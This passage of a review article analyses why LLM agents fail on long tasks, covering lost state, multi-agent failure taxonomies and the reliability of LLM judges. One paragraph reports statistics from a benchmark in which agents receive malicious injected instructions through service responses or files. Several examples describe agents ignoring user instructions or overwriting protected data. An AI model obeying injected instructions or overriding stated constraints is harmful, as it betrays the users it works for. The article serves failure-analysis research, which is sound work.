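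Even here, some of the errors involve keeping track of state. In one plan, the arm picks up a cube, moves to a second cube, and tries to grasp it while still holding the first. The agent had written the first grasp a few lines earlier. "Planning error" is a fair label, but the agent lost track of what its own plan had already done.

The database tasks also give the agent few chances to forget anything. A fixed pipeline picks the relevant tables, splits the question into parts, writes a query and repairs it if it fails. When a user asked for several statistics about the high schools of Amador County, including enrolment, test scores and the number of schools with high poverty, the agent wrote one query that counted only the high-poverty schools. The database and robot-arm tasks contribute only 131 of the 1,995 failures, so excluding them would barely change the pooled memory share. But because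 these tasks test memory so little, the figures of 79% and 95% are not evidence that planning matters more than memory in those fields.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful baseline for how often models break rules when they have no earlier steps to keep track of. In one part of the benchmark, which has 1,109 tasks, a model gets a request and a set of tools and must produce a complete plan in one pass. GPT-5 wrote a correct plan 74.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.1% and GPT-4o 19.5%. An LLM judge found that 16.4% of GPT-5's plans broke a stated constraint, compared with 24.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 43.7% for GPT-4o.

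A long history cannot have caused any of these violations by pushing a rule out of the context or the model's attention, because the rule was in the prompt and the model had not yet done anything. So when an agent breaks a rule at step 80 of a real run, it may have forgotten the rule, or the run may be among the sizeable share in which the model would have broken it at step 1. Labels such as "dropped constraint" do not distinguish these two cases, which is another reason to treat wide counts as upper limits.

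The benchmark also has tasks in which the model sees a partly finished run and chooses the next one to three actions. On these tasks, the share of answers that broke a constraint fell to 5.9% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing one to three actions offers fewer chances to break a constraint than writing a full plan does, so the drop doesn't show that seeing a history helps models follow rules.

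### Whether memory failures grow with task length

Wang and colleagues claim that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. This may be true, and data showing it would be important evidence, but their published results do not test it. They chart success against task length, and failure types against domain and model, but do not break down failure types by length.

The study's design does give it some indirect support. For the web and operating-system tasks, the researchers took tasks that GPT-5-mini solved every time in a baseline run and made them longer, so the added length contributed to its failures on the longer versions. But they lengthened the web tasks by joining several independent requests into one, such as summarising the reviews of a brush, finding the cost of a cancelled order and finding the cost of a pending one. An agent with three requests has more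 to remember, but it also has more to plan and more chances to misread a page.

Claude's results are evidence against a simple link between task length and memory failure. Claude also failed far more often on long tasks (a later section covers the shape of that decline), yet memory limitation accounts for only 2.2% of its failures. On operating-system tasks, 44% of its failures fell under "environment", which covers both outside disturbances and an agent's failure to notice what a command did. In one printed run, the shell stops returning any output, even for a plain `echo`. Such problems also have more chances to occur in longer runs. Longer command-line tasks probably did expose a memory problem in GPT-5-mini, but Claude's failures on them mostly had other causes.

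### Losing one's place among tools

A narrower category shows lost state more clearly. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) collected 142 failed runs in which GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 called tools to handle airline bookings, retail orders, files, customer records and medical records. The researchers divided each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed, ignoring errors that the agent corrected itself.

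Exploration failures, in which the agent doesn't gather the information it needs, made up 27% to 30% of the total, depending on the model. Only a small part of this group is lost state. In a "state awareness failure", the agent is wrong about where it is in the environment. Typically it has changed directory several times, misremembers which one it is in, and runs a file operation in the wrong place. This counts as lost state because the agent's own commands put it there, so it once had the information.

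Three of GPT-4.1's 53 failures (6%) were of this kind, all on file tasks. This kind made up 23% of GPT-4.1's failures on file tasks, 29% of GPT-4.1 mini's and about 10% of o3's. The other four sets of tasks have no directory to lose track of, so the low overall share partly reflects the choice of benchmarks.

The outcome alone would not identify these cases. If an agent saves a report to the wrong directory, the expected file will be missing, but as *ProbeAgent* (2026) points out, a failed write can also leave a file missing, and it needs a different correction. Tools such as AgentDebug and AgentRx, which analyse finished runs to locate errors or guide feedback, have to use the record of the run to distinguish the two causes.

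Most of the other exploration failures came from medical tasks. In ten of GPT-4.1's eleven medical failures, the agent did not find all the information the task required. One common reason was that a tool returned only part of a patient's record by default. Agents often did not know this and went ahead with incomplete data. They had never seen the missing entries, so better memory would not have helped in those cases.

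Song and colleagues then changed the tools but not the agents. The command for changing directory now returned the new location and its contents. The medical tool showed how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved. Other tools returned sorted lists, ran common calculations, checked requests against company rules, or made a likely next call in advance. The counts below are for GPT-4.1 on the 150 tasks the researchers studied while designing the changes.

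| First failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| State awareness | 3 | 1 |
| Navigation (information not found) | 13 | 2 |
| Processing tool output | 14 | 6 |
| Breaking a domain rule | 4 | 4 |
| Not following the user's instruction | 7 | 11 |
| Running out of turns or tokens | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 53 | 32 |

Total failures fell by 21, but state awareness failures fell by two, so reminding agents where they were can explain only a small part of the gain. Averaged over the three models, success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points across the five sets of tasks. The average gain was 11.8 points on tasks used to design the changes and 7.0 points on tasks held back for testing. The researchers made all the changes for a set of tasks at once, so these gains do not show how much any single change contributed.

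Instruction failures rose because some agents that got past their earlier errors went on to ignore something the user had asked for. Counting only the first failure had hidden this problem. That method is especially likely to miss cases where an agent forgets an instruction from the start of a run, because this is likely to happen late. The runs were also limited to 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task, so the agents never built up enough history to strain a model's memory.

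### When the information is there but the context is crowded

Before the changes, the largest category in the table was processing tool output, where agents had the data they needed but handled it wrongly. They picked the wrong item from a list, compared two prices incorrectly, or gathered every handling time for a set of customer cases and then miscalculated the average. When Song and colleagues gave a model only the essential data for such an operation, it consistently got the answer right. The model also applied domain rules correctly in isolation but broke them in the middle of a run. The researchers attribute these failures to distraction from system prompts, user messages and earlier tool results.

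If that explanation is right, the failure is close to the kind of lost state in which information remains in the context but the agent fails to use it. The test does not quite establish this, because a prompt that contains only the relevant numbers removes the clutter and also spares the agent from having to select them. An agent might fail at that selection even in an uncluttered context. A fairer comparison would remove only the earlier history and keep all the data from the failed step, relevant or not.

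In the wide count, state awareness failures, broken rules and ignored instructions together make up 14 of the 53 failures, or 26%. Including errors in processing tool output raises the count to 28, or 53%. Many of these errors are plain mistakes in arithmetic or comparison, so 26% is the more reasonable ceiling for failures from lost state.

### How clicks and screens compete with memory

An agent that uses a graphical interface usually works from screenshots, choosing where to click or what to type. It can misread the screen or miss a button, or the screen can change before the click arrives. Any of these can leave it with a false belief for the rest of the run. For example, an agent might click just beside "Save", assume the file is saved and close the program. Twenty steps later, it looks for changes that don't exist. This failure can be mistaken for a memory problem, as can an overlooked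 error message.

Human labels from recent runs suggest that most failures involve faulty reasoning or planning. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,019 runs on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, of which 57% failed. Annotators tagged each failed run with one or more types of error, and 86% had a reasoning or planning error. At most 14% of failures therefore involved only memory, perception or action errors.

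That limit applies only to memory as a cause separate from planning. If an agent forgets a constraint and then makes a plan that violates it, the run could get both tags, and such runs may be common among the 86%. The researchers had removed runs with frozen screens, network failures or persistent bot blocking, so broken environments account for little of the remainder.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the most detailed account of long graphical tasks, gives lost state a more prominent role. In it, the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators present 108 desktop workflows, half of which take a skilled person more than about 1.6 hours. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. The same model scores 83.5% on a checked version of the original OSWorld benchmark, whose median task takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab concludes that the agents can operate the interface well enough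 but fail because they lose track of constraints, overlook new information, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checks.

The group bases this on a qualitative reading of example runs, which it sorts into five kinds of failure. Two are close to lost state. Agents miss or drop information, such as a required file format from the instructions, or they lose details from early in a run because they kept them only in their compressed reasoning. The other three are clicks that arrive too late, weak knowledge of a field or file format, and poor checking.

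A task about submitting an expense claim is the clearest example of lost state. Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report, but the exact daily allowances and attachment details had changed by the time it submitted the claim. In a booking task, a pop-up advertisement moves around the page. The agent correctly identifies its close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. The agent is in a loose sense acting on outdated state, but better memory would not help because it needs to look and act faster. Only six of the 108 tasks have this kind of moving display, while 45 involve precise visual or spatial work, such as rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing.

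### "Hidden state" is broader than lost state

*OSWorld 2.0* also reports that agents are weakest on tasks involving "hidden state", but at least part of this weakness concerns finding information or noticing that it has changed, rather than remembering it. The term covers four kinds of challenge, and a task can involve more than one. In 43 tasks the agent must infer something that the instructions do not state, such as an employee number that appears only in an old report. An agent can fail these tasks because it never finds the information, not because it loses it. The agent must track many items in 43 tasks, which does test whether it keeps state. In 39 it must choose between conflicting or outdated records, and in ten the situation changes while it works.

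Scores on hidden-state tasks and visual tasks don't differ much either. On tasks that change midway, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned partial scores of about 45 and 46 out of 100. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on precise visual work (43.9) and on editing images, video or audio (44.0). With only ten changing tasks, and many tasks in more than one group, these differences are too small to rank the groups by difficulty. They suggest that Opus 4.7 found visual work about as hard as a changing situation. XLANG Lab warns that such scores do not show why a run failed, and relies more on a separate check of whether each agent reached the relevant challenge and failed because of it.

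Two runs of the same purchase-order task show that one description of a failure can cover different causes. The task tests whether an agent keeps up when new chat messages change the approval rules, the budget and the permitted vendors while it is working. Both agents ended with a wrong list of purchases. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row, which looks like careless editing. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one person's approval of a software purchase. It may have overlooked the approval, forgotten it or never opened the message, and only a step-by-step reading of the run could show which.

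Agents also struggle with some tasks that require them to remember little. XLANG Lab classed a task as easy for people if a skilled user would need less than 30 minutes. Agents averaged under 30% of the available points on 44% of these tasks, and over 70% on only 11%. The group links the gap mainly to moving interfaces and to checking edited media by eye, both of which are hard for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots. An agent could still lose state during half an hour of computer work, but lost state doesn't explain a failure to close a moving pop-up, which takes a person a second or two.

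## What failed multi-agent runs show

A team of agents can lose information in ways that a single agent can't, because its members have to pass what they know to each other. Even so, in the best-known collection of labelled multi-agent runs, lost state accounts for only 5% of failures on a narrow count. On a wide count the figure is about 44%, but more than a third of that is repeated steps, which are also common in successful runs.

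In a *multi-agent system*, several agents work on one task, often as copies of the same language model with different instructions. One may plan, another write code and a third test it. Many systems also have an *orchestrator*, an agent or an ordinary program that decides which agent acts next and what each one sees.

### How a team loses what its members know

Suppose a team of agents is changing the dates in a shop's customer emails. The user tells the lead agent that nothing in the `billing` folder may change, and the lead hands the work to a coding agent with the message "update the date helper". The coding agent finds two files with the right name and edits the one in `billing`. Neither agent has forgotten anything, since the coding agent was never told the rule and the lead still has it in context. This is not lost state by the strict definition, which concerns what a single agent once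 knew. But the team had the information and acted without it, so it makes sense to count such cases when the whole team is the unit of analysis.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, describe a run in which an agent in charge of a phone app had the required format for login names but did not send it to the supervising agent. The supervisor did not request it either, and kept trying to log in with the wrong name until the task failed. A larger context window would not have helped, since the missing fact was never in the supervisor's context.

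The risk is greater when the agents belong to different owners and keep their contexts private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures of such teams. One is "scope distortion", which it treats as a sharper form of disobeying the task's specification. Another is "delegation without integration", whose closest equivalent in ordinary teams is ignoring another agent's input. The paper also claims that lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps do not arise when each agent holds its own context, because they require a shared process. That seems too strong. Even if the agents share no history, each still has its own, and single agents also repeat steps and lose parts of their history.

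Agents that share documents can also end up working from stale copies. If a planning agent changes a document after a coding agent has read it, the coding agent still has the old version in its context and may build on it. The harness can prevent this by sending the full document to every agent after each change, but that uses many tokens and crowds the context. In *Token Coherence*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that five agents receiving an 8,192-token plan at each of fifty steps would read about two million tokens, most of them unchanged text.

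His solution comes from computer processors, whose cores keep local copies of shared memory. When one agent changes a document, the system marks the other agents' copies as invalid, and each agent must fetch the new version before using the document again. In simulations, this cut token use by 84% to 95%, depending on how often the documents changed. The simulations didn't have agents do real tasks, so they don't measure how many failures stale copies cause.

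### How MAST was built

Cemri and colleagues call their scheme MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Six annotators read 150 runs from five systems and described what went wrong, without starting from a fixed list of failures. The runs averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. The annotators compared and merged their descriptions until they found no new kinds of failure in new runs.

Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the resulting definitions consistently. In the first round, on five runs, agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect.) After they revised the definitions, kappa rose to 0.92 and 0.84 in two further rounds of five runs each. The paper reports the average, 0.88. The final definitions are usable, but that figure comes from only ten runs, and the annotators had just spent a long time resolving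 their disagreements.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1 with worked examples in its prompt, made it possible to label many more runs. It agreed with the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement. Most kinds of failure are absent from most runs, so a judge can often match the human labels by answering "no".

The latest version of the study covers 1,642 runs from seven systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents as managers, programmers and testers. HyperAgent repairs bugs, AG2 solves mathematics problems, and the AppWorld agents operate simulated everyday apps. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all now old. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

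### What the percentages are shares of

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The last column of the table shows which belong in the narrow and wide counts.

| Failure mode | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** | |
| Disobeyed the task specification | 11.8% | Wide |
| Disobeyed its role specification | 1.5% | Wide |
| Repeated steps | 15.7% | Wide |
| Lost conversation history | 2.8% | Narrow and wide |
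| Unaware of when to stop | 12.4% | – |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.3%** | |
| Reset the conversation | 2.2% | Narrow and wide |
| Failed to ask for clarification | 6.8% | – |
| Drifted off task | 7.4% | Wide |
| Withheld information | 0.85% | Wide |
| Ignored another agent's input | 1.9% | Wide |
| Reasoning and action did not match | 13.2% | – |
| **Verification** | **23.5%** | |
| Stopped too early | 6.2% | – |
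| Checked incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | – |
| Checked incorrectly | 9.1% | – |

The 14 shares add up to 100% even though one run can have several failure modes, so they are shares of all the labels assigned, not of runs. Parakhin misreads the figure for lost history, describing it as 2.8% "across all traces", and also puts this failure mode in the wrong group.

The difference matters when estimating how many runs lost state. If the average run had three labels, modes that make up 5% of labels could affect up to 15% of runs. A mode that usually appears alongside many others will also make up a small share of the labels in this table, even if it appears in a good number of runs. Some of the labelled runs succeeded, so a label does not always mark the cause of a failure.

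### The two counts

A narrow count of lost state comes to 5.0%. It includes only lost history and conversation resets, which are both close to lost state by definition. In lost history, an agent's context is unexpectedly cut short and the agent returns to an earlier point in the conversation. In a conversation reset, the dialogue restarts without good reason, which can discard the progress made so far.

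Cemri and colleagues found these two modes mainly in runs with CodeLlama-7B, a small open model from 2023. Runs with better models would therefore have a lower narrow count. They also found the two modes only in failed runs. A weak model is likely to fail for many reasons, so this pattern could have more to do with CodeLlama than with lost history, and it may not mean that losing the history usually makes a run fail.

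The wide count adds repeated steps, disobeyed task and role specifications, drift, withheld information and ignored input, which brings the total to 44.2%. Repeated steps and disobeyed task specifications account for over 60% of this total. Its closeness to the system design total is a coincidence.

As in the single-agent studies, these added labels also cover failures unrelated to memory, such as when an agent ignores a colleague because it disagrees. "Unaware of when to stop" could arguably be included in the wide count, which would raise it to about 57%. But that label covers both agents that lost the stopping condition and agents that never had a clear one, and the second case seems at least as likely in systems with badly written instructions.

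The narrow count is higher than the 1.2% that Rahman and colleagues found for single agents, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using multiple agents. Their study counted every wrong step, whereas MAST records only whether a failure mode is present in a run. The MAST runs also used weaker models.

### Repeated steps in successful runs

Step repetition is the largest part of the wide count. If it is a sign of the kind of forgetting that makes runs fail, it should be more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues found it in both. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to their own runs. For one model, step repetition appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones.

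The agents in that study worked alone, diagnosing faults in cloud software from logs, measurements and alerts, so the study tests the repeated-step label rather than teamwork. An agent may have good reason to query the same service twice, for example after learning that the fault began earlier than it had thought. Successful runs may also have lasted longer, giving them more chances to repeat a step. Repetition could still waste time and context in some failed runs, but because the label is more common in successful runs, it cannot by itself identify the cause of a failure. Without repeated steps, MAST's wide count falls from 44% to about 28%.

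(The study also prints a breakdown of failure modes whose percentages match those of Cemri and colleagues. It should not be taken as a second, independent measurement.)

Jha and colleagues found that agents often abandoned their stated plans, and that o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 each did so in more than half of cases. They give three reasons: agents forget earlier steps of the plan as the context grows, keep steps that new evidence has made pointless, or decide too soon that they have found the cause. Only the first is lost state, and they do not report how common each reason is.

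The other problem was missing evidence. When an agent failed to use the evidence that would have identified the fault, it had usually never fetched that evidence. In a few cases, the agent had the evidence in its context and ignored it. Agents doing this kind of work therefore seem to fail more often because they never obtain information than because they lose it.

### Letting software keep the records

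Jha and colleagues also built a system in which an ordinary program keeps track of the work for the model. The program lists the components to examine, records a verdict for each, and decides where to look next. The model sees one component at a time, along with messages about its neighbours, and judges whether the component is healthy, the origin of the fault, or only a symptom. If a verdict changes, the program has the model examine the neighbours again. The design resembles a team of agents with private contexts, except that no agent has to remember what to pass on.

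A scenario counted as solved if the agent identified the faulty component in at least two of three runs. With GPT-5.1, an ordinary agent solved 11% of the 35 test scenarios, and the new system solved 89%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 74% to 94%. Removing the messages between components lowered the new system's rate with GPT-5.1 only to 83%.

Besides keeping records, the program made the search systematic and gave the model less text to read at once, and either change could have produced much of the gain. The systematic search probably mattered a great deal, since the ordinary agents had often failed to look in the right place. The gain therefore doesn't show that poor record-keeping caused most of the original failures.

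Jha and colleagues also tried to separate these effects by giving an ordinary agent the same procedure as written instructions, with no program to keep the records. GPT-5.1 then succeeded in at least two of three runs in only 3% of scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. They conclude that managing the search, the messages and the reasoning together overwhelms the model. They may be right, but Gemini had succeeded in 74% of scenarios without the instructions. The result therefore shows that models find it very hard to follow this procedure without a program to keep the records. It doesn't show that agents working in their usual way fail because they lose track.

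### When agents talk each other out of the answer

In some multi-agent systems, the agents all answer the same question instead of dividing the work. They read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified the errors in 3,211 debates of this kind that ended with a wrong answer. The questions came from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields, and the agents ran on open models of various sizes.

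The scheme has six broad categories, none of which is for memory, and a debate can fall under several. Failures of recovery or correction appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%.

This absence means a little more than in other schemes, because the researchers also asked people to describe what went wrong in 200 debates before seeing the categories. About 98% of the errors they described fitted one of the six. If agents had often forgotten the question or their own earlier answers, people would probably have noticed, although some of those cases could have been classified under recovery. Debates also give agents little to forget, because they last only a few rounds, the question does not change, and there are no files or accounts to track.

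The 94.9% figure needs care because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover from its errors. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. The largest difference was in persistent wrong framing, where the agents keep misreading the question even after a correction. It appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

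An agent that drops a correct answer after reading other agents' replies was probably persuaded by the majority rather than forgetful, since the answer is usually still in its context. Pitre and colleagues found that premature agreement made agents more likely to ignore later corrections and tool results. A count of lost-state failures that includes ignored evidence would cover many of these cases, even though better memory would rarely fix them.

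Access to information mattered more than team size. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The agents had never had the missing facts, so this improvement, too, came from giving them new information rather than helping them keep what they already had.

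### Memory problems that developers report

Memory is more prominent in the problems that developers report. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) covers 944 reports about several agents working together, selected from 22,848 closed reports in 21 popular open-source projects, including AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT. "Memory Problem" was one of the three most frequent causes, along with problems in the workflow and in connecting tools.

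Each item counted here is a report about software, so the counts only loosely track failed runs. One bug that discards the history between two agents might ruin thousands of runs but produce a single report. People also report what they can see and what a programmer can fix. They are likely to report a crash when loading saved history, but often won't report an agent that quietly drops one of six requirements. The projects also contribute unevenly, with 142 of the 944 reports coming from adk-python, Google's agent development kit.

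Still, these reports include a cause of lost state that is often missed when runs are labelled. An agent may lack its history because the harness never passed it on. An LLM judge reading the run will probably attribute the loss to the agent, but a developer may find the fault in the code. It can then be fixed like any other software bug, and a better model would make no difference.

Some of the reported problems are mundane. In one from the CrewAI project, a manager agent had the right information, but the handoff failed because it sent its instructions to another agent as structured data when the receiving side expected plain text. The developer who reported the problem proposed a fixed message format.

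### When the scoring is at fault

A successful run can also be scored as a failure because of how its answer is formatted. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) re-implemented more than 20 published methods, most of them multi-agent, and scored their answers to the same mathematics problems under five rules. AgentVerse, a system that assembles a team of agents for each problem, scored 79.0% when a language model extracted its final answer and compared it with the correct one, but 25.6% under a common rule that matches text.

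The method and the underlying model were the same, so the difference of 53 percentage points comes from the scoring. AgentVerse appears to fail on 74.4% of problems under the text-matching rule, but a net 72% of those failures disappear under the other scoring method. The lower score is almost certainly misleading, because the language-model methods agreed with human judgments more than 98% of the time, while the best text-matching rule agreed only 65% of the time.

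The choice of rule also changed which systems looked best. A method called MAV came first under the language-model scoring and tenth under one of the text-matching rules. Anyone who used that rule to select failed runs for study would have collected many in which the agents solved the problem. A judge asked to explain such a "failure" could easily find an error to blame, because nine in ten of the successful debates that Pitre and colleagues studied contained one.

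## How reliably the cause of a failed run can be identified

Labellers agree fairly well on whether an agent went wrong and at which step, but much less on what kind of mistake it made. The existing labels are reliable enough to show that faulty actions and plans outnumber recognisable memory failures in coding work, but not to distinguish a memory share of 1% from one of 4%.

### How far labellers agree

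Two annotators labeled Rahman and colleagues' runs, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first mistake was. (Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement.) The team discarded the few runs where a third annotator could not resolve the disagreement, so mistakes are probably a little easier to identify in the published runs than in failed runs in general.

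Classifying the mistakes was harder. When a second LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, relabelled them, its agreement with the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.66 on the family of error, 0.64 on whether a mistake was a root fault or a cascade from an earlier one, and only 0.30 on the exact category. Agreement was only 0.81 on whether a mistake fell in the first, middle or last third of the run, even though that follows from the step number.

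A kappa of 0.66 across all ten families is a poor measure of agreement on one as small as memory. If the second judge used each family about as often as the first did, chance agreement would be about 28%, and the two would have chosen the same family for roughly 76% of mistakes. They would have disagreed on about 1,700 of the 6,967 mistakes, about twenty times the 86 that the first judge assigned to memory. If the second judge had rejected all 86 memory labels, the kappa would have fallen by less than 0.02. Both judges are Gemini models, so they may share biases that make them agree more than two unrelated judges would.

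Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61 between human annotators and 0.84 between the humans and their LLM judge. The judge's higher agreement is odd, but it can happen if the researchers compare the judge with a settled human label or adjust its instructions using the same runs. A bigger problem is that they checked only 40 runs. If memory limitation was as common in those runs as in the full set, about four had it, and the judge could have mislabelled most of those four and still scored well overall.

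A high agreement figure may not carry over to another judge either. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) asked several models which of 13 MAST failure modes were present in 393 runs. The reference labels were "yes" 30.5% of the time, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched them 69.5% of the time, more often than any model in the main results. When the models answered "yes", they matched the reference labels 18% to 32% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. These results show that the labels depend heavily on the judge and its instructions, but not which judge was wrong, because most of the reference labels probably came from the LLM judge that Cemri and colleagues used.

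Agreement seems to improve when a judge can investigate the failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 among humans for a scheme that separates agent failures from defects in the task. GPT-5.2 Codex reached 0.833 when it could run the code and tests itself. Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's failures. Collecting more runs does not correct this bias, because the errors lean in the same direction and don't cancel out.

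### What labelling errors do to a rare category

Suppose that lost state really causes 20 of every 1,000 failures, a true share of 2%. A judge will recognise some of the 20 and will wrongly apply the label to some of the other 980. The share it reports is the sum of the two:

reported share = (true share × fraction recognised) + (share of other failures × fraction mislabelled)

The table shows the result for four hypothetical judges. Their error rates are assumptions, but none is implausible given that two real judges agree on exact categories with a kappa of 0.30.

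| Lost-state failures recognised | Other failures mislabelled | Correct labels | False labels | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 5.9% |
| 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 11.4% |

The judge that reports the correct 2.0% does so by luck, since half of the cases it flags are false alarms and it misses the same number of real ones. The judge that recognises the most real cases gives the worst estimate. False alarms distort the estimate more than misses because a judge has 980 chances to raise one and only 20 chances to miss a real case.

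Raw agreement between judges would not reveal the problem. If two judges had the error rates in the second row and made their errors independently, they would agree about this label on 97% of failures, but their kappa for it would be only 0.24.

By the same arithmetic, a low count is more informative than a high one. Rahman and colleagues' judge put 1.2% of mistakes in the memory family. If the true share were 20%, the judge must have missed at least 94% of the real cases, which is hard to believe. A true share of 3% or 4% is quite possible, since the judge would have had to miss only about two thirds of the real cases.

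Wang and colleagues' pooled figure of 11% for memory limitation, by contrast, could be mostly false alarms. As the last row shows, a true share of 2% could produce it. Those false alarms would have to be concentrated in GPT-5-mini's runs, though, because the judge rarely applied the label to Claude's.

### Why lost state is easy to miss and easy to over-assign

Lost state is harder to spot in the record than a rejected command, which leaves an error message. When the agent fails to use a fact, nothing at that step shows it. A judge has to notice that the step depended on something, find the earlier step where the agent saw it, and check that nothing had changed in between. In the invented run about the shop's emails, 22 steps and many test logs separate the agent's note about the two files from the edit where the agent ignored it, so the judge has to read the same long history that the agent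 handled badly.

It is easy to blame lost state too often, because someone who knows that a run failed can usually find an earlier fact that would have helped and say the agent forgot it. The agent may instead have misread the fact, or considered it and decided it didn't matter.

An agent that holds on to a false belief after seeing contrary evidence may remember the evidence but trust its own earlier reasoning too much. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tested for this kind of trust with single false claims in mathematical and logical reasoning. They placed the same claim, word for word, either in the model's own thoughts or in a message attributed to a user, a tool or a memory store. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when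 it was attributed to one of these other sources. A judge could easily record a failure caused by such trust as "ignored evidence", which the wide count includes.

The choice of labels can affect the result as much as the choice of judge. Jiang and colleagues' scheme for coding failures has no memory label, while *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten types of failure, three of which concern context. "Insufficient context" means essential information was missing from the model's input, "context miss" means the model overlooked something in its history, and "wrong context" means it relied on irrelevant or misleading information. A judge that picked labels at random would attribute 30% of failures to context under the second scheme and none to memory under the first.

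The choice of tasks can also distort the share of failures attributed to each cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a benchmark of 24,000 runs in which agents encounter malicious instructions. Among the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had reached the agent through a response from a service, but 84.6% of all classified tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds ratio between services and local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between them. Similarly, a benchmark that gives agents little to remember can understate the share of failures caused by lost memory.

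### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A judge usually has to locate a failure before explaining it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tests this on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs labelled by people. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction alone would turn the failure into a success. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. The methods did better in aggregate than on single runs, which would be expected if some of their errors cancelled out. The human annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

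Newer models diagnose failed runs better, but still not dependably. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in each failed run.

| Judge | Software runs, exact step | Software runs, within three steps | Terminal runs, exact step | Terminal runs, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
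| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

On the science runs, which average ten steps, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63.2% of the time. Rahman and colleagues conclude that longer runs are harder to diagnose. That is plausible, but the science tasks differ from the others in more than length. Their preprint still has a placeholder for the chart that should show the same effect within each field.

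Some judges also missed failures altogether. Claude Opus 4.6 detected only 32% of the failed software runs. GPT-5.5 detected 82%, but about two in five of the software runs it flagged were correct.

These results don't directly undermine Rahman and colleagues' counts of error families, because people had already marked the wrong steps before the judge classified them. In most of the other studies, the judge had to pick a cause from a run in which no one had marked the errors.

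Bi and colleagues divide the judge's work into smaller tasks to make it easier. Their system, AgentScope, first converts a run into a graph of its steps, each with a summary of its purpose, reasoning, action and result. It then checks the graph separately for each type of failure, for example by asking a language model whether an action matches the purpose stated just before it. Finally, it compares the suspected failures and picks the one that best explains the outcome.

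AgentScope was tested on 303 originally successful runs, each with a failure planted in it. It found the exact step of the failure in 28% to 35% of runs, depending on the model behind it, compared with 18% for the best simple prompting method. It identified the right type of failure in 42% to 46% of runs, compared with 18% to 21% for a plain LLM judge. The scoring for types was lenient, since a run counted as correct if any of the proposed types was right.

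On the Who&When runs, AgentScope had little or no advantage when GPT-5.1 was the underlying model. Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that Who&When generally marks the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. If an agent recovers from an early mistake and later fails for another reason, two careful labellers could pick different steps without either being wrong.

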